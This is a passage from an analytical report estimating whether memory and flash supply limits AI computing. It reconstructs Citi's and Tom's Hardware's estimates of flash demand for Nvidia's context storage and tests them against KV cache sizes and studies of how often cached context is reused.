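# Memory and storage supply as a limit on AI computing: estimating the gap between demand and output

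## What memory and storage AI systems use, and what a shortage means

Memory holds the data a computer's processor is working on, and storage keeps files when the power is off. AI data centres buy very large quantities of both because an accelerator (a chip built to train and run AI models, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU) does nothing useful until data reaches it. In 2026 buyers and suppliers reported shortages of all the main types. Whether those shortages limit the growth of AI computing depends on how much memory and storage the new accelerators need, and how much the factories can supply once phones, PCs, cars and ordinary servers have taken their share.

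AI systems use DRAM, NAND flash and nearline hard disks. DRAM is fast working memory that loses its contents without power. Its types include DDR5 (the standard type for servers), LPDDR (a low-power type) and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Solid-state drives (SSDs) store data in NAND flash, which keeps it without power. Nearline hard disks are high-capacity magnetic disks for bulk storage. The faster types cost more per byte, so a data centre uses all of them and moves data between them.

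### From the accelerator to the hard disk

HBM sits closest to the processor. In *Scaling the Memory Wall*, Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025) describe it as a vertical stack of DRAM chips with an unusually wide connection to the processor, with more than 1,000 wires per stack in the HBM3E generation. An ordinary circuit board has no room for that many wires, so the manufacturer mounts the processor and its HBM side by side on an interposer, a thin layer that carries the wiring. This step is called advanced packaging, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC calls its version CoWoS. Shipping a finished accelerator requires processors, HBM and packaging capacity.

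Nvidia sells many of its accelerators by the rack, a cabinet of connected chips. The specification for its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack lists 72 GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors (CPUs). Each GPU carries 288 GB of HBM, which makes 20.7 TB for the rack, and the CPUs together have "up to" 54 TB of LPDDR5X. Because every rack of this model contains the full 20.7 TB of HBM but may contain less than 54 TB of LPDDR5X, the number of racks gives an almost exact total for HBM and only a maximum for LPDDR5X.

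After CPU memory, the next levels are SSDs in the server or rack, then the flash and hard disks that many racks share over a network. Access gets slower at each level, from nanoseconds for HBM to 10 to 100 nanoseconds for CPU memory, microseconds for local SSDs and milliseconds for shared storage, according to Nvidia's account of its storage design. That design has no separate level for hard disks, as The Next Platform's *AI Eats The World, And Most Of Its Flash Storage* (2026) points out, although hyperscalers (the largest data-centre operators) and cloud companies buy about 95% of the world's disk drives. An estimate based on Nvidia's recommended equipment will therefore tend to leave out hard disks.

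### What training needs to store

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts over many passes through batches of text. Patel and colleagues explain that during training, HBM holds the weights, the intermediate results of each layer (activations), the corrections calculated from those results (gradients), and running statistics that help the software set the size of each correction.

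Outside HBM, training uses storage mainly to supply the training data and to save checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model, according to *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025), which describes a cluster used by the AI company Zyphra.

Training text takes up little storage. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of Apertus, a Swiss model, on up to 4,096 GPUs. Once converted into the numbered fragments of text that a model reads, the dataset came to about 63 TB, not much more than the CPU memory of a fully equipped Vera Rubin rack. The supercomputer had 5,000 TB of fast flash and 100,000 TB of hard disk. The team moved the dataset to flash because the original file system's speed had become uneven when many GPUs read from it at once. They needed the flash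 for its speed much more than its capacity, so a storage purchase can be a poor measure of how much data the buyer has.

Checkpoints are the heavier load for a large model. The GPUs in a training run work in lockstep, so one failure can stop a run that has been going for weeks, and a checkpoint lets the operator restart from the last save. *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns* (2025) gives other reasons for keeping checkpoints, such as pausing a run for a more urgent job or going back to find where training became unstable. Together, the checkpoints can reach terabytes. In the usual method, which *DataStates-LLM* (2026) describes, the system copies the checkpoint from GPU memory to CPU memory, then writes it to storage in the background while training continues. For a short time, the same data therefore takes up space in GPU memory, CPU memory and storage.

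Storage traffic during training comes in bursts. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) recorded a training run on 504 GPUs. At the start of a session, the machines read from shared storage at a combined rate of about 230 GB per second, and each loaded roughly 200 GB into its own memory over about 25 minutes. Network reads then fell to almost nothing until the next checkpoint, when writes exceeded 20 GB per second. An operator has to buy storage that can handle the bursts, because a system sized for average traffic would be much too small.

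### What a model in use needs to store

A trained model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. HBM holds the model's weights and its KV cache, which stores intermediate results for text the model has already processed so that it doesn't have to compute them again. For each new token, the GPU reads the weights and the entire cache. Patel and colleagues conclude that the speed of most language models in use depends on how fast memory can deliver data, whereas pre-training is more often limited by computation. Reinforcement learning, now a large part of training, consists mostly of having the model generate text, so the difference between training and use has become less clear.

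A model's weights stay the same size however many people use it, but the KV cache grows with the length of every conversation and document in progress and eventually overflows HBM. Software then moves less-used parts of the cache to CPU memory and rarely used parts to SSDs. Repeated rewriting wears out flash, so Patel and colleagues expect AI agents that fetch documents and rapidly change their cache to rely more on DRAM. In January, Nvidia (2026) announced context storage, a shared flash layer for KV cache that sits between local SSDs and general shared storage.

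An operator can delete a KV cache because the model can compute it again, though this takes accelerator time. An accelerator cannot work without its HBM, whereas operators buy flash for KV cache to save computing. Demand for this flash should therefore depend on the price of flash, the price of accelerator time, and how often users return to the same text.

### How factories turn wafers into bits

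Memory makers start with silicon wafers and print many chips on each. Output in bits comes from three numbers:

**Output = wafers started × bits per wafer × yield**

Here bits per wafer assumes that every chip works, and yield is the fraction that does. Makers can raise output without new buildings by moving to a finer process that fits more bits on a wafer. Micron named such process changes as the main source of its 2026 bit growth (the yearly percentage change in the quantity of memory) in both DRAM and flash in its *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025). But newer processes have more steps and each wafer spends longer in the factory, so the same factory produces fewer wafers. In *Why Micron’s Singapore NAND Expansion Marks a New Phase of Capacity Planning*, TechInsights interprets Micron's $24 billion flash factory in Singapore mainly as a way to prevent this decline. If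 TechInsights is right, adding the announced capacity of new factories to present output will overstate future supply.

The total number of DRAM bits produced also depends on the product mix. Micron gives a "trade ratio" of 3 to 1 between HBM and DDR5, meaning that the wafer capacity that yields one bit of HBM could have yielded three bits of DDR5. By June, S&P Global (2026), summarising Micron's updates, put the ratio at more than three and rising with each generation. At a ratio of 3 to 1, if a maker moves 30 of every 100 DDR5 wafers to HBM, the remaining 70 produce 70 units of bits and the other 30 produce 10, so total output falls from 100 units to 80 although the factory is as busy as before.

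Part of the explanation is that an HBM chip needs space for vertical connections through the silicon to reach the chips above it. Patel and colleagues compare two SK Hynix products and find 85% more bits per square millimetre in ordinary DDR4 than in HBM3. That accounts for a factor of nearly two, though the comparison uses older products from a different maker than Micron. Production losses must account for most of the rest. The Next Platform attributes the three-for-one ratio to stacks that fail in assembly, since a maker cannot take a bad stack apart and reuse the good chips. Stacking losses compound, so if 99% of bonds succeed, 92% of stacks survive eight bonds and 89% survive twelve. But stacking alone would waste two chips in three only if about one bond in eight failed. Patel and colleagues think the larger yield problem arises earlier, when the maker processes the wafers, which is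 more consistent with these figures.

Few companies can respond to a shortage. *AI Has a Memory Problem* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron produce more than 90% of DRAM. The same three companies make the HBM in the leading American AI chips. Flash has a few more makers, including Kioxia, SanDisk, Solidigm and China's YMTC.

A new memory factory costs $15–20 billion, according to CSIS. *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, gives at least two years to build and equip one. The market research firm TrendForce, citing the Korean newspaper Chosun Daily, gives at least three years, but counts until yields are stable, which is the date that matters for supply. At the end of 2025, Micron planned to break ground on a New York site in early 2026 and supply memory from it starting in 2030, which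 fits or exceeds the longer estimate. In a talk abstract for the trade association SEMI, Mike Howard of TechInsights says that equipment deliveries, line conversions and new factories all take several years. CIGI also finds that makers, remembering earlier price collapses, are wary of building too much. Output can therefore change only a little within any one year, and most of the adjustment is in prices and in who gets the chips.

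### The basic estimate

Most attempts to measure the pressure from AI begin with a multiplication:

**Demand = racks shipped × capacity per rack × adoption rate**

Capacity per rack is the number of terabytes of one component that a buyer installs for each rack. The adoption rate is the fraction of racks that come with the equipment at all. It is 1 for HBM and may be far lower for something optional, such as context storage. Two more formulas connect the result to the market:

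**Share of supply = demand ÷ total output**

**Shortfall = all demand, AI and other, − total output**

In a hypothetical case, a company ships 10,000 racks in a year, each rack is designed for 200 TB of context storage, and half the buyers take it. Demand is 10,000 × 200 × 0.5, or 1,000,000 TB, which is one exabyte (EB). If the world's factories make 10 EB of flash that year, this demand is 10% of supply.

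A 10% share of output can occur in a glut or a severe shortage, because it doesn't include demand from other uses. If output is 10 EB and some AI equipment needs 1 EB, its share is 10%. If other AI equipment needs 3 EB, and phones, PCs and all remaining uses would take 8 EB at last year's price, total demand is 12 EB and the shortfall is 2 EB. One analyst may report this shortfall as 20% of output and another as 17% of demand, so published percentages are comparable only if they have the same denominator.

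The phrase "at last year's price" matters a lot because demand falls as prices rise. If flash becomes more expensive, some phone makers put less of it in their phones and some people keep their old laptops. In the table, AI buyers pay whatever is necessary, while other buyers cut back.

| Price (last year = 100) | Context storage for the racks (EB) | Other AI demand (EB) | All other demand (EB) | Output (EB) | Shortfall (EB) |
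|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| 125 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 10 | 1 |
| 150 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 0 |

The factories make the same 10 EB in every row, and the racks take the same 10% of it. Only the price differs, and as it rises the shortfall shrinks from 2 EB to zero. A claim that flash is "20% short" therefore has no definite meaning without a price. Sales records don't show the shortfall, because customers cannot buy more than makers produce or hold in stock. The missing 2 EB exists only in orders and intentions, and orders are a poor measure of demand during a shortage. A firm that fears running out has reason to order more than it needs, and CIGI mentions reports of hoarding by buyers ranging from street traders to large manufacturers.

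### Three meanings of "bottleneck"

People who call memory a bottleneck for AI may have any of three situations in mind, and these have different consequences.

The strictest kind of shortage is a hard ceiling, where nobody can make more units in the period at any price. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) places HBM and advanced packaging close to this case. Manufacturers produce both almost exclusively for AI, so once AI chips absorb the whole output, chip designers can't get more by outbidding other industries and have to wait for new capacity. Whether the ceiling holds depends on the length of the period. A DRAM maker can convert DDR5 lines to HBM if it can get the tools that form the vertical connections, so buyers who can't get more HBM this quarter at any price may be able to pay for more in two years.

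A bidding contest is a looser limit, in which AI buyers can get more units only by taking them from other customers. Epoch AI describes the supply of advanced processor wafers in 2024 and 2025 this way, because phones, PCs and networking equipment used most of them. Ordinary DRAM and flash have a similarly wide range of customers. CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* (2026) finds that the large technology firms can afford the higher prices, while makers of consumer electronics raise theirs, and smaller companies and universities lose access to computing. In a bidding contest, cost holds back AI, and most of the shortage falls on other buyers.

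The remaining case is a delay, in which the memory arrives months after the accelerators that need it. This lowers the computing in service this year but may leave the eventual total unchanged. Spare chips from another supplier do not always help, because a manufacturer must first test and approve a new part. CSIS notes that this takes carmakers substantial time.

Speakers often switch between these meanings of "shortage". *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026, in *Fortune*) quotes Gerry Chen, head of the Taiwanese memory company Team Group, warning of a point at which "even money can't buy goods". Taken literally, that is a hard ceiling. But Chen also says that when suppliers deliver less than their contracts promise, Team Group buys on the open market at prices 30% to 50% above contract. This describes a bidding contest, because the company could still get memory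 by paying a different seller more.

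## Estimates from rack shipments and storage per rack

In January 2026, the month Nvidia announced context storage, analysts at the bank Citi estimated how much flash the company's Vera Rubin racks would need for it. They multiplied a forecast of rack shipments by the terabytes in each rack and got 34.6 exabytes (EB) for 2026 and 115.2 EB for 2027. They put the 2027 figure at 9.3% of that year's world demand for NAND flash. The technology site Tom's Hardware made the same kind of estimate in the same quarter and got less than 0.5 EB a year. Both calculations are simple enough to reproduce in full, and most of the difference between them comes from capacity per rack.

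### Citi's calculation

An account on X named Jukan posted passages from Citi's note. TweakTown's *Oh no* reprinted them, and *NVIDIA's Next Generation of AI Systems Could Alone Gobble Up Millions*, by Zuhair, also drew on the post. Because both articles rely on the same post, their agreement doesn't confirm the figures.

The table reconstructs the calculation. Its last row divides each year's exabytes by Citi's percentage for that year to give the implied world demand.

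| Step | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Context storage per GPU | 16 TB | 16 TB |
| × GPUs per rack | 72 | 72 |
| = Context storage per rack | 1,152 TB | 1,152 TB |
| × Racks shipped | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| = Flash needed | 34.6 EB | 115.2 EB |
| Stated share of world NAND demand | 2.8% | 9.3% |
| World NAND demand implied | 1,234 EB | 1,239 EB |

Citi's estimate starts from 1,152 TB of storage per rack. The two articles give the underlying figure per GPU, which is "up to" 16 TB in TweakTown and "roughly" 16 TB in Zuhair. If "up to" is correct, Citi has multiplied a maximum by 100,000 racks. The calculation also leaves out the adoption rate, so it assumes every rack is fully equipped. The rack numbers were forecasts made months before the first rack shipped.

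The multiplication is correct, but the percentages look wrong. Both imply world demand of about 1,240 EB, so demand would barely grow between 2026 and 2027. Even allowing for rounding in the 2.8% and 9.3%, growth would be less than 3%, which is odd given that Citi expected the shortage to get worse. Someone may have divided both years' figures by the same total. Assuming demand grows by 20%, if 1,240 EB is the 2026 total, the 2027 share should be 7.8% rather than 9.3%. If it is the 2027 total, 2026 demand was about 1,030 EB, and the 2026 share should be 3.3% rather than 2.8%.

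It is also unclear whether the 1,240 EB already includes context storage. Citi presents the new flash as an addition to expected demand, which suggests that the figure excludes it. If so, the 115.2 EB should be added to the denominator as well, and the 2027 share is 8.5%, or 7.2% with 20% growth.

Tom's Hardware gave a much smaller total for world production, "over 800 EB" a year. Citi's 115.2 EB would be 14.4% of that. If both totals described the same year, about a third of demand would be unmet. More probably, one total is out of date or the two forecasters count differently. The same quantity of flash for the same racks can be anywhere from 7% to 14% of the market, so exabytes are the safer figure to use in later estimates.

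### Where the 16 TB comes from

Nvidia's context storage, CMX (first called ICMS and renamed soon after the launch), is a pool of flash that serves a pod, a group of racks with a common network. Its main component is the BlueField-4, a data processor that handles network and storage traffic so that the CPUs and GPUs don't have to. In Nvidia's June 2026 overview of CMX, each compute tray holds four GPUs and one BlueField-4, which sends requests to separate storage machines, where other BlueField-4 chips control the SSDs.

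Nvidia's Dynamo software selects which parts of the KV cache to move out of GPU memory. The BlueField-4 in the compute tray sends them over Ethernet to a storage machine, where another BlueField-4 writes them to flash. Before the model needs those parts again, the software copies them back into CPU or GPU memory so that the GPU does not have to wait. Any GPU in the pod can use any part of the flash pool. A figure such as "16 TB per GPU" is therefore the pool's capacity divided by the number of GPUs, and a pod's owner can change it by adding or removing storage machines.

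The 16 TB comes from the launch presentation by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Lockwood, a storage specialist who works for VAST Data and collected the public information on CMX, quotes the relevant passage. Huang described storage enclosures with four BlueField-4 chips each and 150 TB of flash behind every chip, or 600 TB per enclosure, and said that each GPU would get an extra 16 TB. The pod had 1,152 GPUs, so the pool would need 18,432 TB, or about 31 enclosures. (The number 1,152 turns up twice here by coincidence. A rack has 72 GPUs with 16 TB each, and a pod has 16 racks with 72 GPUs each.)

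Lockwood identifies the enclosure as a product that the manufacturer AIC announced at the same time. It holds 32 drives of 15.36 TB each, or 491.5 TB in total, well short of 600 TB. He counts 36 enclosures for the pod, which would match the pod's total storage exactly if each held 512 TB. Huang was probably rounding, and the hardware design was not yet final. Lockwood notes that Nvidia defined the storage differently three months later, and says he is confused by the inconsistencies.

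Nvidia announced the later design, STX, in March 2026 as a "modular reference architecture", a published design that other companies build and can adapt. TrendForce's *Why AI Inference Is Quietly Rewriting the Memory Market?* (2026) describes an STX rack as having 16 trays, each with four BlueField-4 chips, which together manage about 9,600 TB of storage. That is again 150 TB per chip, so TrendForce may only have multiplied Huang's figure by the rack's 64 chips. Its total is therefore weak evidence that Nvidia or its partners have settled on that capacity.

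For a pod of 1,152 GPUs, one storage rack of 9,600 TB provides 8.3 TB per GPU, and two provide 16.7 TB. Because the figure for two racks is so close to Huang's 16 TB, Nvidia may well have assumed two per pod. Citi's capacity per rack would then be about right for a fully equipped pod, but it would be nearly twice the true figure if the pod had only one storage rack.

Other descriptions of the STX rack imply lower capacities. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, count 32 BlueField-4 units in the rack, two in each of 16 boxes, whereas TrendForce counts 64. But each of the 32 units has two network chips, for a total of 64, while the BlueField-4 in a compute tray has one. The two sources may therefore be counting different parts of the same hardware. If the rack has 32 processors with 150 TB each, it holds 4,800 TB.

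Counting drives gives another estimate of storage per rack. In a separate note on STX, Lockwood describes servers from Quanta and Supermicro with 24 drives each. Sixteen of these servers would hold 384 drives, which would need to be 25 TB each to reach 9,600 TB. High-capacity SSDs commonly come in sizes of 15.36 TB and 30.72 TB, which would give about 5,900 TB and 11,800 TB per rack, respectively.

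| Context storage bought for 1,152 GPUs | TB per GPU | TB per NVL72 rack | EB for 100,000 racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One storage rack: 32 processors, 150 TB each | 4.2 | 300 | 30 |
| One storage rack: 384 drives of 15.36 TB | 5.1 | 369 | 37 |
| One storage rack of 9,600 TB (TrendForce) | 8.3 | 600 | 60 |
| One storage rack: 384 drives of 30.72 TB | 10.2 | 737 | 74 |
| Huang's 16 TB per GPU, as in Citi's estimate | 16 | 1,152 | 115 |
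| Two storage racks of 9,600 TB | 16.7 | 1,200 | 120 |

Every row assumes that all buyers take context storage. Citi's figure is near the top of the range, but a buyer could exceed it by ordering a third storage rack or larger drives. The table shows how much the hardware can hold. Whether models in use need close to 16 TB per GPU depends on the workload.

### How much Nvidia specifies

Nvidia's documents do not specify whether there are one or two storage racks per pod. In the technical article that accompanied the January launch, Nvidia promises "petabytes of shared capacity per GPU pod". A petabyte (PB) is 1,000 TB. One storage rack of the size TrendForce reports would give a pod 9.6 PB, and Huang's figure would give it 18.4 PB. Both totals fit Nvidia's description, but so would a much smaller one, such as 3 PB.

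The fullest account of the pod, which Nvidia published in March, describes 40 racks of five types and 1,152 GPUs. At 72 GPUs per rack, 16 of the 40 must be NVL72 compute racks. The other 24 are networking racks, CPU racks, racks of Groq inference chips and STX storage racks. The account does not include the number of each or any flash capacity, and it describes the rack design used for STX as "highly configurable". Patel and colleagues write that the STX design specifies exactly how many drives and processors a given cluster needs. If so, Nvidia has left those numbers out of its public descriptions. Cloudian, a storage company building STX products, tells customers they can configure the system rack by rack to suit their workload.

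Nvidia's June 2026 datasheet for the compute rack lists HBM and CPU memory but no flash storage. Its product page gives the memory for a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin GPUs as 12 PB of HBM and up to 30 PB of LPDDR5X. At 16 TB of context storage per GPU, the same site would have 640 PB, more than fifty times its HBM. Nvidia would have had good reason to list that much storage if the site could not run without it.

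The documents suggest that context storage is optional, though Nvidia and some of its partners include it in their complete systems. Boyle, in *NVIDIA DGX SuperPOD Sets the Stage for Rubin-Based Systems*, writes that Rubin versions of the SuperPOD, Nvidia's ready-designed cluster, "will integrate" the context storage platform. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* also includes it in a unit of 1,152 GPUs but does not give the storage capacity. However, Nvidia markets CMX as a separate platform with its own storage partners.

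Nvidia's *Key Components of DGX SuperPOD*, the manual for the version built from eight-GPU Rubin servers, also omits context storage. Boyle had included that version in the promise, but the manual's hardware list contains neither CMX nor STX. It calls for two other storage systems and leaves the capacity of the larger one to the storage partner. The manual covers a different machine from the NVL72, so the omission may not apply to the NVL72. Still, a customer can buy Rubin GPUs in a design Nvidia supports and have no context storage.

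The size of the pod also varies. Boyle's SuperPOD has 14 NVL72 racks and 1,008 GPUs, while Huang's pod has 16 racks. One storage rack of 9,600 TB would give each GPU 9.5 TB in Boyle's pod and 8.3 TB in Huang's. An analyst who starts from storage racks per pod needs to know which pod the customer is buying.

In March, Nvidia named eight companies that would use STX for context storage: CoreWeave, Crusoe, IREN, Lambda, Mistral AI, Nebius, Oracle and Vultr. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were not among them, though the list may be incomplete, and some of the largest buyers may have joined later or not disclosed their plans. But Patel and colleagues expect hyperscalers to use their own network cards in Nvidia systems to avoid paying for BlueField. Since Nvidia built CMX around BlueField, hyperscalers may be less likely to adopt it.

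A large operator can also build its own version. Lockwood expects this to be the usual approach at the major AI laboratories because a KV cache is unusually easy to store. The software never changes an entry after writing it, and the model can recompute a lost one, so the operator doesn't need most of the protections that make storage systems complicated. Operators that build their own version still buy flash but don't appear in counts of CMX sales. The adoption rate used to estimate flash demand should therefore be the fraction of racks that come with shared flash for KV cache from any supplier. Nvidia's documents don't give this rate. If half of racks had such storage, with 16 TB per GPU, Citi's 115.2 EB would fall to 57.6 EB.

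The 2026 estimate also has a timing problem. In its *Research Note*, the storage analyst firm NAND Research expected CMX to become generally available in the second half of 2026, when Nvidia also planned to start shipping the racks. To reach 34.6 EB that year, every buyer of the first 30,000 racks would have had to install a new, optional storage product immediately.

### Why Tom's Hardware got so much less

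Tom's Hardware's *SanDisk to double price of 3D NAND for enterprise SSDs* (2026) started from a claim by the investment bank Nomura. SanDisk was preparing to double the price of its flash for data-centre SSDs, and Nomura named Nvidia's context storage as one of the sources of demand. To test this, Tom's Hardware counted the drives. A Vera Rubin rack has 18 compute trays, and each tray has a BlueField-4 with a 512 GB SSD:

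**18 trays × 0.512 TB = 9.216 TB per rack**

**9.216 TB × 50,000 racks = 460,800 TB, or 0.46 EB a year**

The article gives 0.439 EB, apparently because it converts terabytes to exabytes by dividing by 1,024 twice instead of by 1,000, as the decimal units used by drive makers require. The difference hardly matters, since context storage would take about 0.06% of the article's 800 EB figure for world output either way.

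Citi's 1,152 TB per rack is exactly 125 times the Tom's Hardware figure. The rack forecasts also differ, so Citi's yearly total is 75 times the Tom's Hardware total for 2026 and 250 times for 2027.

Tom's Hardware wrongly counted the 512 GB drive attached to the BlueField-4 in each compute tray, which sends requests to the flash pool, and left out the separate storage machines that contain the pool. Two checks confirm this. Four GPUs share each tray's drive, so the count allows 128 GB of flash per GPU. That is less than half of the 288 GB of HBM each GPU already has, and would be of little use for storing cache that has overflowed HBM. The drives in 16 racks would also total only 147 TB, while Nvidia promises petabytes per pod.

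The 9 TB figure is a fair count of a minor component, but it does not measure the size of the pool. So 9 TB and 1,152 TB are not the low and high ends of a range, and a figure between them would not be a sound compromise. Even the lowest row in the table of storage designs, 300 TB per rack, is more than thirty times larger than 9 TB.

Tom's Hardware may nevertheless have been right that context storage could not explain an overnight doubling in SanDisk's prices. Nvidia had not shipped any Vera Rubin racks at that time, so any effect on prices in that quarter had to come from advance orders or expectations.

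### Flash that both estimates leave out

Context storage is only part of the flash that AI systems use. Compute trays can also have their own SSDs, which Nvidia's design uses for KV cache that a single server will soon need again. Tom's Hardware says it could not estimate the total because it did not know how much flash a typical rack contains. Each terabyte of local SSD per GPU adds 72 TB per rack, or 7.2 EB across Citi's 100,000 racks, which is more than fifteen times the whole Tom's Hardware estimate.

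A pod also needs general storage for training data, checkpoints and ordinary files. For its eight-GPU SuperPOD, Nvidia requires a fast shared file system, which many servers can read and write at once, and a smaller one for users' home directories and logs. Supermicro lists both high-performance storage and context storage in its Vera Rubin unit. Some general storage uses hard disks, so an estimate would need to separate disk from flash before adding general storage to flash demand.

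Accelerators outside Vera Rubin NVL72 racks may also use SSDs for KV cache. Nvidia also sells Rubin GPUs in eight-GPU servers, which Citi's count omits unless its analysts converted them into equivalent racks. TrendForce reports that Google and others are introducing their own pods of SSDs for KV cache. AMD and Intel had no equivalent to CMX when NAND Research compared them, but their customers and owners of older Nvidia systems can use LMCache, open-source software that moves KV cache from several makers' accelerators to ordinary drives.

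A smaller omission is the spare flash in each drive. An SSD contains more flash than its stated capacity because it needs room to replace worn cells and reorganise data. A terabyte of SSD capacity therefore takes slightly more than a terabyte of the factories' output.

All of these omissions make the estimates too low as measures of AI's total demand for flash. Replacement has the opposite effect, because a buyer who installs context storage may need less of the storage that previously held KV cache. Operators already moved KV cache to local SSDs or network storage before CMX, according to the flash maker Solidigm's *Understanding CMX (Context Memory eXtension) in Data Storage for AI*. NAND Research names Hammerspace, VAST Data, WEKA and Dell as companies that already had ways to put it on flash. Nvidia argues that context storage reduces the capacity needed in general shared storage.

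Suppose an operator had planned to buy 400 TB of shared flash per rack for KV cache, but buys 1,152 TB of context storage instead. Factories have to supply 752 TB more per rack than planned, but Citi's method counts all 1,152 TB. If every buyer were in this position, the increase in 2027 would be 75 EB instead of 115 EB. The 400 TB is invented for the example, and the real figure might be close to zero for an operator that previously discarded old cache and recomputed it.

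Citi's claim that the 1,152 TB is "additional" is the one most open to doubt. Patel and colleagues regard CMX as a new name for storage servers that data centres were already attaching to their GPUs, with BlueField in place of another Nvidia network card. To the extent that they are right, forecasts of data-centre SSD demand already included some of the 115.2 EB, and adding all of it to Citi's 1,240 EB would count those drives twice.

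## Estimates from what models need to store

How much of a rack's context storage a model would fill depends on the size of its KV cache, the number of tokens the service processes, and how long the operator keeps the cache. Cache sizes differ so much between models that the 16 TB per GPU in Citi's estimate would be far too little to hold three days of cache for some services, and probably more than enough for others.

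### The size of a KV cache

For each token, a layer of a language model calculates a key and a value, which are both lists of numbers. When the model processes a later token, it compares that token with the stored keys to find which earlier tokens matter, then combines their values. This operation is attention. In its standard form, it needs a cache of this size:

**KV cache in bytes = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × tokens × bytes per number**

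The factor of 2 is for the key and the value. Layers are the successive stages of calculation applied to each token. Within a layer, several "heads" perform attention in parallel, and the number of KV heads is how many separate sets of keys and values the layer keeps. In grouped-query attention, a common design, several heads share one set. The head dimension is how many numbers each key or value contains, and a 16-bit number takes 2 bytes.

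Meta's Llama-2-70B uses grouped-query attention, with 80 layers, 8 KV heads and a head dimension of 128. A Microsoft team, Arya, Bari and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads*, uses it as a stand-in for the company's confidential models. At 16 bits per number, one token needs:

**2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 1 × 2 = 327,680 bytes**

At that size, 16 TB holds about 49 million tokens.

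A recent model from the Chinese company DeepSeek changes nearly every factor in the formula. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the model has 40 layers, but only four of them calculate a cache for the full text, and most of the others reuse it. Three of those four merge every two tokens into one entry, so the model stores 3 × ½ + 1 = 2.5 entries per token. One list of 512 numbers serves as both key and value, which removes the factor of 2. At 4 bits per number the list takes 256 bytes, plus 32 bytes of scaling factors. A further 68 bytes hold an index that helps the model find relevant entries. The total per token is:

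**2.5 × (256 + 32 + 68) = 890 bytes**

The figure of 890 bytes per token excludes a second cache that the layers keep for the most recent 128 tokens. DeepSeek holds this second cache in CPU memory for a few minutes and does not write it to long-term storage, so 890 bytes is the right figure for shared flash. At that size, 16 TB holds the cache for 18 billion tokens, 368 times as many as with Llama-2-70B.

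Other current models fall in between. GLM-5.2 takes about 60,000 bytes per token with 8-bit numbers on the servers of Kingsoft Cloud, according to Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The KV Cache Working Set*. DeepSeek's previous small model, V4-Flash, needed about eight times as much long-term storage as V4.1-Flash. The last column of the table uses contexts of 68,000 tokens, a typical length for Microsoft's research agent after 30 calls to the model. (A context is all the text the model takes into account for one answer.)

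| Model | Bytes per token | Tokens in 16 TB | 68,000-token contexts in 16 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B, 16-bit | 327,680 | 49 million | 720 |
| GLM-5.2, 8-bit | about 60,000 | 270 million | 3,900 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 7,100 | 2.2 billion | 33,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 890 | 18 billion | 264,000 |

### How long it takes to fill 16 TB

If an operator deletes each piece of cache after a fixed time, the storage it needs is:

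**Storage per GPU = new tokens per second per GPU × bytes per token × seconds kept**

Only new tokens take up more space, because text already in the cache is not stored again. DeepSeek guarantees that its long-term cache lasts at least 72 hours, or 259,200 seconds. To fill 16 TB in that time, a GPU would have to process about 190 new tokens per second with the Llama-2-70B layout, or 69,000 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

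In Microsoft's Deep Research agent, the model read 52 tokens of context for each token it wrote, and about 80% of that context was already in the cache, which leaves roughly ten new tokens of context per token written. At that ratio, 190 new tokens per second corresponds to fewer than 20 tokens of output per second, which is slower than a chatbot usually answers a single user. A rate of 69,000 corresponds to more than 6,000 tokens of output per second from every GPU, averaged over 72 hours. The older layout would therefore fill 16 TB long before the 72 hours were over, while many services would probably never fill it with the newer one.

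How long an operator keeps cache matters just as much. Keeping it for 72 hours takes 72 times as much storage as deleting it after one hour, so how much flash is worth buying depends on the value of old cache.

### How soon services need old context again

A stored cache is useful only if a later request begins with the same text. Each key and value after the first layer depends on all the text before it, so the model can reuse the cache up to the first difference and must recompute the rest. The hit rate is the fraction of the text that the system finds in the cache. Beyond a certain capacity, more storage mostly holds cache that no later request will use.

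Wang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KVCache Cache in the Wild*, recorded traffic on Alibaba's cloud in December 2024 and February 2025. One workload came from chatbots and similar consumer services, and the other from business customers' programs. Even unlimited storage would have given hit rates of only 62% and 54% respectively, because the rest of the text was new. In the consumer workload, 90% of cache blocks (small groups of tokens) were not used again after 612 seconds.

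The team then calculated the smallest cache that would keep every block the service was going to need. For Llama-3-70B and the consumer workload, this was four times the GPU memory available for cache, or about the 128 GB of CPU memory per GPU in a typical server with eight A100 GPUs, so the service would hardly have needed flash. Citi's 16 TB per GPU is 125 times that 128 GB. The business workload needed less than the GPU memory already set aside for it.

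These results are too low for a service in 2026. The calculation assumes that the system can predict exactly which blocks it will need and deletes the rest immediately, which no real system can do. Conversations were also short. Requests that continued an earlier exchange averaged about 6,000 tokens, a small fraction of what AI agents now carry from one step to the next.

*When Fancy Eviction Fails* (Liu, Yu and Yang, 2026) examines traffic with more agents, using records of more than 20 billion tokens from two public services. Liu, Yu and Yang simulated caches from 24 GiB, the scale of GPU memory, to 12 TiB (about 13 TB), the scale of a shared pool. Most reused blocks stayed useful for less than 30 minutes, and 99.7% of the gaps between requests within a session were shorter than 22 minutes. Almost none of the blocks in use at any moment had been in use two hours earlier. They conclude that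 capacity for older blocks brings no benefit.

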